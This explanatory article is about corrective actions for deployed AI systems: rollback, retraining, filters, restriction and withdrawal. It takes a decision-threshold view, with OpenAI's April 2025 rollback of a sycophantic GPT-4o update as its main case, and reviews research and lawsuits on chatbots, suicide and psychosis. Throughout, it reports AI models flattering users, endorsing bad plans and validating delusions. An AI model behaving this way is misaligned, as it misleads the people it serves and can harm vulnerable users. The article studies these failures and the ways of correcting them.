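# Deciding whether to roll back, retrain or restrict an AI system when it is unclear that it caused harm

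## Corrective actions and the problem of proving cause

Deployed AI systems are sometimes suspected of harming someone. Users of a chatbot report a crisis after long conversations, a hospital notices that its alert system missed sick patients, or a car with driver assistance hits a stationary lorry. More people use the system every hour, but nobody can yet show that it caused the harm. Its operator, or a regulator or court with power over the operator, has to decide whether to leave the system alone or take a *corrective action*, meaning any change to a deployed system because of suspected harm, from a new filter to full withdrawal.

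Waiting for proof means deciding to keep running a system that may be causing harm. Acting early also has drawbacks, because most systems do something useful and the *fallback*, whatever people would use instead (an older version, a rival product, a human or nothing), may do it worse. How strong the evidence should be before anyone acts therefore depends a good deal on the action.

### The range of corrective actions

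*Deployment corrections*, a report by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts the options for developers of advanced models into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can call on the model, restrictions on its features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. It borrows from cybersecurity the distinction between containment, which keeps an incident from spreading, and remediation, which repairs its cause. The report addresses catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, and its tools work only while the developer controls access to the model. A developer cannot retrieve a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) once they are on other people's computers.

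The five groups do not list *rollback* or *retraining* separately. Rollback replaces the current version of a system with an earlier one, and retraining changes the model itself by further training, on new data or towards new goals. The report mentions rollback as a fallback for customers who cannot do without the service, and retraining as one way to remove a dangerous capability. Both should be listed separately when the suspected harm falls short of catastrophe and the operator wants to keep the product. The table below adds them, in rough order of severity. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates for a model that runs on the operator's own computers; makers of cars and medical devices usually need longer.

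| Action | Time to take effect | What it leaves unfixed | How easily the operator can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions (the standing text that the operator places ahead of every conversation) | Minutes to hours | The model's own tendencies, which can resurface in long or unusual conversations | Very easily, by putting the old text back |
| Added filter (a separate check that blocks certain requests or answers) | Hours to days | Whatever the filter fails to recognise | Very easily |
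| Restriction (fewer users, fewer uses or fewer functions) | Hours to days | Harm among the users and uses that remain | Easily, though some customers will have left |
| Rollback | Hours to days, if the old version is ready to run | Faults that both versions share; changes that the newer version made to stored memory or other systems | Fairly easily, while both versions remain available |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Faults that nobody has yet looked for in the new model | Only by returning to the old weights, fault included |
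| Withdrawal | Minutes to hours | Harm that has already spread, and any harm from the fallback | Slowly, since a relaunch calls for evidence of safety |

The quick actions at the top have a downside, which falls mostly on people with harmless requests. A filter that blocks talk of overdoses will also block a nurse who asks about them for work. *PatchBench* (2026) measured this effect for a related kind of quick repair, in which engineers alter a model's internal signals while it runs so that it refuses a request it had wrongly answered. Many of the methods also made the model refuse similar harmful requests, but they made it refuse harmless requests that resembled them too. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, a method called AST scored 3.1 points higher than a more selective method at correcting responses to the similar harmful requests, but 27.4 points lower at leaving responses to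 the harmless ones unchanged.

If the reports concern one feature, such as the model's ability to act through other software, the operator can restrict the system by switching off that feature and keeping the rest. O'Brien and colleagues also describe cutting off access for everyone except a list of customers who depend on the system for safety. Both approaches require the operator to know who its customers are and what they do with the product, which is often unclear when people reach the model through another company's app.

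Rollback is the obvious candidate when reports of harm begin soon after an update. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists a return to "known-safe model checkpoints" (saved earlier versions) among the responses for which the field still needs playbooks. But when the cause is unclear, nobody knows that the earlier version is safe; it may just have had fewer users or less attention. O'Brien and colleagues allow for this by extending the removal of a model from the market to its previous versions when it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem.

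Rolling back also takes preparation. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that operators should treat rollback as a recovery procedure and test it in advance, because restoring an old prompt may not be enough. The old version may also need its former settings and tool versions, and a snapshot of stored memory from before the change. If the newer version has written to outside systems, someone has to reverse those entries one by one, and some effects, such as an email a customer has already read, cannot be reversed. Vendors have only partly prepared. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented procedures for slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and shutting down the platform, and found partial coverage at four vendors.

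Withdrawal, at the bottom of the table, is technically simple, and companies have done it fast. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours over toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica after three days over fabricated output. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither system had existed long enough for other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate more as models are built into other people's software.

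It is hard to say how often operators take steps of this kind. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, gathered 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found an explicit response in 6,893 of them. They tried to sort the responses with an MIT taxonomy that draws on 13 published frameworks, but had to add a category for "corrective and restrictive actions". So the frameworks for managing AI risk had little separate coverage of what organisations do after something goes wrong. The articles are weak evidence of anything more, because news stories usually report what a company announced and seldom whether it helped.

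### Why retraining produces a new system

Retraining is the only action in the table that targets a cause inside the model, so it appeals to people who want to solve the problem rather than just contain it. But all of a model's tasks share the same billions of weights. Changing the weights to correct one behaviour also changes others, and engineers cannot tell which ones from the weights alone.

Retraining can have strange side effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes two experiments with fine-tuning, or further training on a fairly small set of examples. Fine-tuning on insecure computer code made models misbehave on requests unrelated to code, and fine-tuning on outdated bird names led to nineteenth-century behaviour more broadly. Researchers chose those examples to expose the effect, so the results provide little evidence of how often an ordinary repair goes wrong. *Training language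 models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tests something closer to a decision a company might make. Models trained for warmth gave more wrong answers, and the increase was larger when the user had stated a belief in the question. An operator who retrained an assistant after complaints that it sounded cold could cause the same problem.

Routine updates have a milder version of the same problem. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared six pairs of old and new versions of openly available models. Every new version was better on average, by 4 to 29 percentage points. They also counted negative flips, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version got wrong. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 43 to 125, depending on the pair, and the new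 versions failed on 10 to 17 of those. Earlier, *MUSCLE* (2024) reported negative flips of more than 60 per cent in some updates, with more of them where the overall improvement was small, and *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them after even the slightest changes to the training process.

These are wrong answers on test questions, and Sheng and Lu's models are small by current standards, so an operator cannot use the figures to estimate how many people a retrained system would injure. The figures do undermine the assumption that a new version would pass every test the old one passed. Operators also need to start a new record of harm after retraining, because months of use without a certain kind of accident are only weak evidence about the replacement model.

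Negative flips also complicate rollback, because restoring the old version loses the answers that only the new one gets right. Sheng and Lu tried a compromise, sending the riskiest-looking tenth of questions to the old version and the rest to the new one. One of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. The method helps only when it fixes more errors than it introduces.

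### Four questions about cause

"Did the system cause the harm?" can mean at least four things, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the others open.

- *General causation*: can the system cause this kind of harm at all?
- *Specific causation*: did it cause, or contribute to, the harm in this particular case?
- The version question: does the fault lie in the current version, or in the product as a whole?
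- The fallback question: would people have come to less harm with whatever they would have used instead?

The distinction between general and specific causation comes from court cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, written for American judges, that epidemiology (the study of disease in populations) mainly addresses general causation and does not by itself establish what made a particular person ill. The version question arises because operators change AI systems so often. The fallback question matters for any product, and an operator considering withdrawal has to address it, although courts can usually decide a compensation claim without doing so.

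The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A pharmacy chain's AI assistant answers questions about doses. A month after version 4 replaces version 3, a man is hospitalised after taking twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and his family blames the assistant. Investigators find that version 4 gives a dangerously high dose in 2 of every 1,000 answers, so it can cause overdoses. But the logs show that the man asked his question an hour after he had swallowed the tablets, so the assistant did not cause his overdose. Version 3 makes the same mistake equally often, and customers who have only the printed leaflet get the dose dangerously wrong 5 times in 1,000.

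In this example rollback would achieve nothing, and withdrawal would raise the number of overdoses. The chain still has good reason to act on the mistake, perhaps by sending every question about doses to a pharmacist, even though the case that started the inquiry turned out to have another cause. If version 3 had instead made the mistake once in 10,000 answers, rollback would be the sensible first step, and the log evidence about this one man would hardly affect that decision. Specific causation, which decides whether his family has a claim, is often the least useful of the four for choosing a corrective action.

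Investigators rarely have figures as clean as these. They start with a count of reports, which means little without the *exposure* (how much people used the system) and the *base rate* (how often the same harm occurs among similar people who do not use it). Even a higher rate among users may reflect *confounding*, where a third factor makes use of the system and the harm appear together. For example, people who are already confused about their medicines may be the most likely to ask an assistant about them. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) notes that, apart from randomised drug trials, epidemiologists can only observe people's exposures, not control them. A software operator can answer the version question more easily, since it can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the answers, as Sheng and Lu did.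 This works for a wrong dose but much less well for harm that builds up over weeks of conversation, because the user would also have responded differently to the other version.

### Two errors and the break-even probability

Whoever decides before the evidence is complete can mistakenly remove a harmless system or keep a harmful one. Requiring stronger proof of harm before removal makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. The second is also easier to notice, because a harmful system that stays in use keeps generating reports of harm, whereas the people a withdrawn system would have helped may never find out, and nobody keeps a record of them.

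Other fields act before they know the cause. O'Brien and colleagues cite the Covid-19 trials that AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused after a participant fell ill, without knowing whether the product was the cause. Restarting was slower than stopping. AstraZeneca, for example, needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom to continue one of its trials. O'Brien and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI scenario in which, while the chief executive is asleep, a night team shuts down a misbehaving model partly because the cause is unknown.

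A *threshold* is the strength of evidence at which someone takes a corrective action. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes it as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no decision. Doctors use different thresholds for different treatments. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. The same doctor wants to be almost certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy.

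A short calculation shows where the threshold should lie. Let *p* be the probability that the system causes the suspected harm. Let *H* be the net daily harm if it does: the harm that acting would prevent each day, minus any harm from the fallback and any benefit that the system brings even so. Let *B* be the benefit that users lose each day if the operator acts and the system is in fact harmless. Leaving the system running then has an expected cost of *pH* a day, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B* a day. Acting is the cheaper choice when

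*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *B*. Dividing by *B* + *H* gives the *break-even probability*, above which acting has the lower expected cost:

*p\** = *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose a harmless system is worth 1 unit a day to its users and a harmful one does 9 units of net damage a day. Then *p\** = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. If the probability that the system is harmful is 0.1, leaving it alone and acting have the same expected loss, 0.9 units a day. If the probability is 0.3, the expected loss is 2.7 units a day from leaving it alone and 0.7 from acting.

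A threshold of 0.1 is far below the usual standard of proof in civil courts, "more likely than not", which means a probability just over 0.5. The formula gives 0.5 only when *B* and *H* are equal. When *H* is nine times *B*, an operator who waits for the civil standard to be met will, on average, do a good deal of damage while waiting, even though the system is probably harmless during that time.

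The formula comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) presents the original version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor weighs the gain from treating a sick patient against the harm of treating a healthy one. Removing a harmful system corresponds to treating the sick patient, so the formulas are the same with *B* and *H* swapped. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same thing twice, once in the probability and again in the outcomes. This mistake is easy to make with AI. An operator might think there is a 0.2 chance that the system does 9 units of harm a day, but cautiously enter *H* as 1.8 because the harm is uncertain. The break-even probability is then 0.36, so the operator does nothing. With *H* correctly entered as 9, the break-even probability is 0.1, and the operator's estimate of 0.2 is well above it.

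*H* can also be negative. In the pharmacy example, the leaflet does more harm than the assistant, so withdrawal fails the test at every value of *p*, even if it is certain that the assistant causes overdoses. The fallback question therefore has to come before any argument about how much proof is enough.

Each corrective action has its own threshold. Suppose that with a filter, harmless users would lose only 0.1 units a day and 6 of the 9 units of harm would be prevented. The filter is worth using if the probability that the system is causing the harm is above 0.1 / 6.1, or about 0.016. Withdrawal is better than doing nothing above a probability of 0.1, but it should now be compared with the filter. Users would lose a further 0.9 units and a further 3 units of harm would be prevented, so withdrawal is better than the filter only above 0.9 / 3.9, or about 0.23. O'Brien and colleagues reach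 a similar rule without the arithmetic, recommending a low threshold for gentle responses such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown. The calculation leaves out the one-off costs of switching and the chance to learn more by monitoring or by rolling back in stages.

The formula also leaves open whose losses to count. The company loses revenue when it pulls a product, while most of the harm from a bad one falls on users and the people around them. If the company bears only 1 of the 9 units of harm, the formula gives it a threshold of 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to set the threshold too high for reasons like this, including lost customers and rivals who don't show the same restraint. This problem is one argument for legal triggers that don't depend on the company's own estimate.

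## The April 2025 rollback of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and rolled the update back within days because the model had become too flattering. Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*, which means that a model agrees with its users, praises them or endorses their plans more than the facts warrant. OpenAI had no proof that the update had hurt anyone, and its tests had shown that users liked it.

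### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff spent the following two days watching early usage and user feedback. Complaints came in right away. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other answers were more worrying. VentureBeat (2025) noted widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

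On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to CTV News. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version first and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

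OpenAI later explained in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next main model, that a system prompt is easy to change but affects a model's answers less than further training does. The new prompt could therefore reduce the flattery for a day or so, but it could not replace the rollback.

### Training on users' approval

To build each version of a chat model, OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave) and whether users like the answers. The signals' relative weights shape how the finished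 model behaves.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

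Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that when users ask for advice, the main signal scores a frank answer 2 points higher than a flattering one. The thumbs ratings add 1.2 points to the flattering answer, and a second change adds 1 point. With either change alone, the frank answer still wins, by 0.8 points or by 1, so testing each change separately would find nothing wrong. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

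OpenAI published this diagnosis only three days after the rollback and called it an "early assessment". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had offered another explanation. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes him as writing that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that the teams who examined the update's ingredients blamed the training, which had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their explanation agrees with the early assessment, but it also comes from inside OpenAI.

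Outside evidence supports part of the diagnosis. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who read or received advice about personal conflicts from sycophantic and non-sycophantic models rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality. A reward that depends on such ratings would favour flattery. OpenAI's work on GPT-5 shows that rewards can also reduce sycophancy. The company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On its own test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast default model scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

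GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, though, and neither result shows which change in the April update made the model sycophantic. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the update again several times, leaving out a different change each time, and compare the results. It reported no such test in the post-mortem or in the system card's section on sycophancy.

### Why OpenAI launched the update

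Most of the evidence before launch was favourable. The update did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and in A/B tests, in which the company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

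Expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault before launch and lacked only a measurement of it.

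OpenAI describes the decision as whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched the update because users who had tried the model liked it, but a week later said this was "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

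The A/B result was in fact weak evidence on the point in dispute. Training had rewarded answers that users approved of, and the A/B test then measured approval again. A more helpful model would win that test, but so would a more flattering one, so winning it gave OpenAI little reason to believe one explanation over the other. Only the testers were looking at the difference between them. (A small A/B test is also unlikely to detect a rare harm, however good its measures are.)

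If OpenAI had held the update back for a few weeks to investigate, users would only have gone without some modest improvements for that time. The break-even probability for a delay was therefore low, and a vague suspicion from experts could easily have put the probability of harm above it. But OpenAI seems to have required the doubters to produce the same kind of evidence as the A/B results.

### Why the rollback was easy

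After launch, OpenAI could act without showing that the update had harmed anyone, because it had behavioural evidence, which shows what the model does rather than what happens to its users. If it had relied on reports of breakdowns among users, it would have had to work out the base rate and rule out confounding. A screenshot of ChatGPT praising the cereal cafe requires neither step, because the answer itself is the fault. The behaviour was already undesirable under the Model Spec. It was also fairly simple to link the behaviour to the update, since complaints had surged as soon as the update came out.

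Behavioural evidence is useful only if people can agree on what they are seeing. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) suggests that they can when the difference is large. Participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than chatbots designed to be less so. Two updates of the same product usually differ less, and the people in OpenAI's A/B test used the April version without objecting to it.

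Users also lost little from the rollback. The previous version was about a month old, and hundreds of millions of people had already used it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two improvements for 25 April, better timing in saving memories and stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics. Suppose these were worth 1 unit a day and the flattery, if it was real, did 2 units of harm a day through annoyance alone. Keeping a flattering update would then do a net harm of 1 unit a day, and removing a sound one would lose 1 unit a day, so the break-even probability that the flattery was real is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. By Sunday OpenAI was close to certain that it was real, so it did not need to know whether the flattery was also dangerous before rolling back the update.

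Rolling back the update quickly was also in OpenAI's own interest, because its most vocal users were mocking the product in public. The company would have had less reason to hurry if users had enjoyed the fault in private.

### What sycophantic answers do to people

OpenAI acted before researchers knew much about the effects of sycophancy. Several controlled experiments have since measured them, mostly over short periods and in ordinary adults.

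Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an extended version of their study in *Science*, under the same title and with 2,405 participants in three experiments. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute that someone had posted to a Reddit forum. Readers there had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants then read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn live chat with a model that was either sycophantic or not.

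After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1 point (25 per cent) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also about half a point (10 per cent) less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes, where people felt 62 and 43 per cent more in the right and were 28 and 21 per cent less willing to make amends. People stated these intentions right after one conversation, and nobody checked who later apologised.

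One of the experiments also varied whether the replies were warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. This made no significant difference to either outcome. If an operator responds to complaints by making a chatbot sound less gushing, but it still takes the user's side, the fault may therefore become harder to notice while still affecting users' judgement.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. Afterwards, the sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots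 without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, which is a further reason to distrust A/B tests as a check on flattery.

Sycophancy may also mislead people who reason perfectly well. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider someone who has seen some data *d*₀, forms a guess *h*\* about the rule behind them and tells it to a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example drawn from the true process. A sycophantic one replies with an example *d*₁ that fits the guess. If the user takes *d*₁ for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, then, averaged over all the guesses and examples that might come up,

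E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

As a group, such users learn nothing from the chatbot, but each becomes more confident in their initial guess.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people who had to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". When the chatbot gave random examples that obeyed the rule, 29.5 per cent of participants found it, compared with 5.9 per cent when they used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in its default state. This fits the theory, but participants unexpectedly did somewhat better, at 11.8 per cent, when the same model was instructed to be enthusiastic and agreeable. Choosing examples that fit the user's guess seems to be a different behaviour from flattery, and a company could train away the flattery without changing how the model chooses examples.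 On a more practical task, *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' wrong beliefs than a highly sycophantic one.

The main result on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, on matters such as investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI model before deciding. The model was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet compared with no chat, it moved choices away from people's initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, and it made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82.3 per cent had predicted that the model would push people further in the direction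 they were leaning. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the benefit, but choices still did not become significantly more polarised than without any chat.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues find that a sycophantic model is worse than a franker one. Conlon and Schwardmann find that people do better with a sycophantic model than with no model, probably because it still mentions things they had overlooked. An operator considering rollback needs the first comparison, since users will keep talking to a chatbot either way. The second is more relevant to withdrawal. The studies also cover different topics, and a model may give useful advice about a share portfolio but bad advice about a quarrel with a sister.

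None of the experiments can settle whether flattery causes rare, severe harm such as psychosis. A few thousand volunteers with everyday problems would include few people at high risk, and researchers could not ethically expose high-risk people to a model they expected to harm them.

### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI told users that the restored version gave "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March. It was probably better than HH, but they report that it was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had referred on X to "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", as Engadget reported in *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, and eWeek traced users' complaints to the update of 27 March. OpenAI therefore had reason to doubt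 the older version when it restored it. The timing also suggests that the April changes do not fully explain the sycophancy.

Comparing HH with GG could show that HH, the newer version, was worse, but not that GG was acceptable. OpenAI needed a sycophancy test with a pass mark to establish that, and its launch process had none. A second rollback, to a version before GG, would also have been harder to justify than the first, because users would have lost more and the evidence against GG was less striking.

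After the rollback, GPT-4o was still sycophantic. By OpenAI's own measure, the latest version in August 2025 was almost three times as sycophantic as its replacement, GPT-5. GPT-5 came out 100 days after the rollback, and for most of that time GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Families later sued OpenAI over deaths that they linked to ChatGPT. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

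Rolling back to an even earlier version might not have solved the problem either. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When a fault is this common, an operator may have no version without it to restore, in which case rollback only gives the operator time to retrain the model.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

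In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as hallucination, deception and personality, as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics like A ...".

OpenAI has made clear progress on measurement. Three months later it published sycophancy scores for GPT-5, and in October 2025 it released further evaluation sets alongside an update it had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. But its promise matters most for faults that nobody has a score for yet, as was the case with sycophancy in April.

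OpenAI can still reverse an update quickly. In June 2025 it rolled back a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. It announced no cause, so the threshold for that rollback was apparently low. However, the evidence was a count of flagged content, and it was only available after launch.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Users' frequent return visits had been one of the arguments for launching HH.

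In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in its answers. The phrases were a minor fault, but an expert tester could have noticed them in an afternoon, so either the testers missed them or OpenAI launched the model anyway. OpenAI had also promised to explain known limitations when announcing small updates, but its notes on the tone changes in February, March and May 2026 mention only improvements.

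Release notes cover only what a company has released, so they would not show a launch that testers had stopped. Outsiders can see that OpenAI now measures sycophancy, but they cannot tell from these notes whether OpenAI would act on a tester's unease and delay an update that had just done well in its A/B test.

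## Chatbots, suicide and psychosis

OpenAI could justify the April 2025 rollback by pointing to what ChatGPT wrote. Later that year, families and former users made a more serious claim, that conversations with GPT-4o had led people into psychosis or suicide. Testing that claim requires finding out what happened to users and what would have happened to them without the chatbot. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, restored it, added safeguards and finally retired it without knowing either. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, also lacked this information when it closed its main feature to children.

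### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Three days earlier it had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but it did not give this as a reason for the removal. Users protested. Some had grown attached to the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later said that some of them had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

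On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. That month the company described plans to make ChatGPT more empathic, point users to crisis lines and have human reviewers check some threats of physical harm (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*). It added parental controls in September. In November two legal groups filed seven more suits, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. In December 42 state attorneys general demanded safeguards from chatbot developers.

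OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said in its announcement that newer models now had the qualities people had missed and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention the lawsuits. *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, a machine-written summary in the OECD's incident database, counts eight suits and presents the retirement as a response to them. There were at least ten, since two more had followed in December over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother. Nothing in OpenAI's announcement supports the claim that the suits led to the retirement, but this proves little, because a company facing ten lawsuits has good reason not to call a product change a safety measure.

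The 0.1 per cent figure shows that retiring GPT-4o would inconvenience only a small share of users, but it is almost no guide to risk. If ChatGPT had 800 million users, 0.1 per cent would be 800,000 people, and those who still chose a warm, agreeable model every day probably included many of its most attached users. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o in its API, through which other companies build on its models, so outside apps could still offer it. If OpenAI had thought the model too dangerous for the public, it would presumably have restricted the API as well.

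Character.AI gave a different kind of reason when it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. It cited press reports and regulators' questions about how such chat might affect teenagers, even when content filters worked perfectly. It too faced lawsuits, the best known from the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle that case and several others, so no jury weighed the evidence on whether the chatbots had caused harm.

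Character.AI thus restricted its product because it might be harmful, and only for the group in which a mistake would be worst. OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT, with the parental controls and a system that estimates users' ages. The companies may have judged the evidence differently, but they also faced different losses from restricting access. Teenagers use ChatGPT for schoolwork, so they would lose more by being removed from it than by losing a role-playing partner. The break-even probability is therefore higher for ChatGPT.

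### Users in crisis

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that, in a given week, 0.15 per cent of its users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) points out that the figures come from automated analysis and have not been peer reviewed.

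Neither figure measures harm done by ChatGPT, since any product with 800 million users will have many who are ill. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a survey in which 5.2 per cent of American adults reported serious thoughts of suicide. Schizophrenia affects roughly 1 person in 300 worldwide, so about 2.7 million of a random 800 million people would have it. That is several times the number that OpenAI flagged for psychosis or mania in a week.

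The same post announced that OpenAI had retrained GPT-5 to respond better. The company estimated that answers below its standards had become 65 to 80 per cent less common across several mental health topics. On a test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91 per cent of the new version's answers met the standards, compared with 77 per cent for the August version. Clinicians who compared it with GPT-4o counted 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers on this topic. OpenAI had already admitted that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-turn test in which the August version got worse as the conversation went on and the October version stayed more stable.

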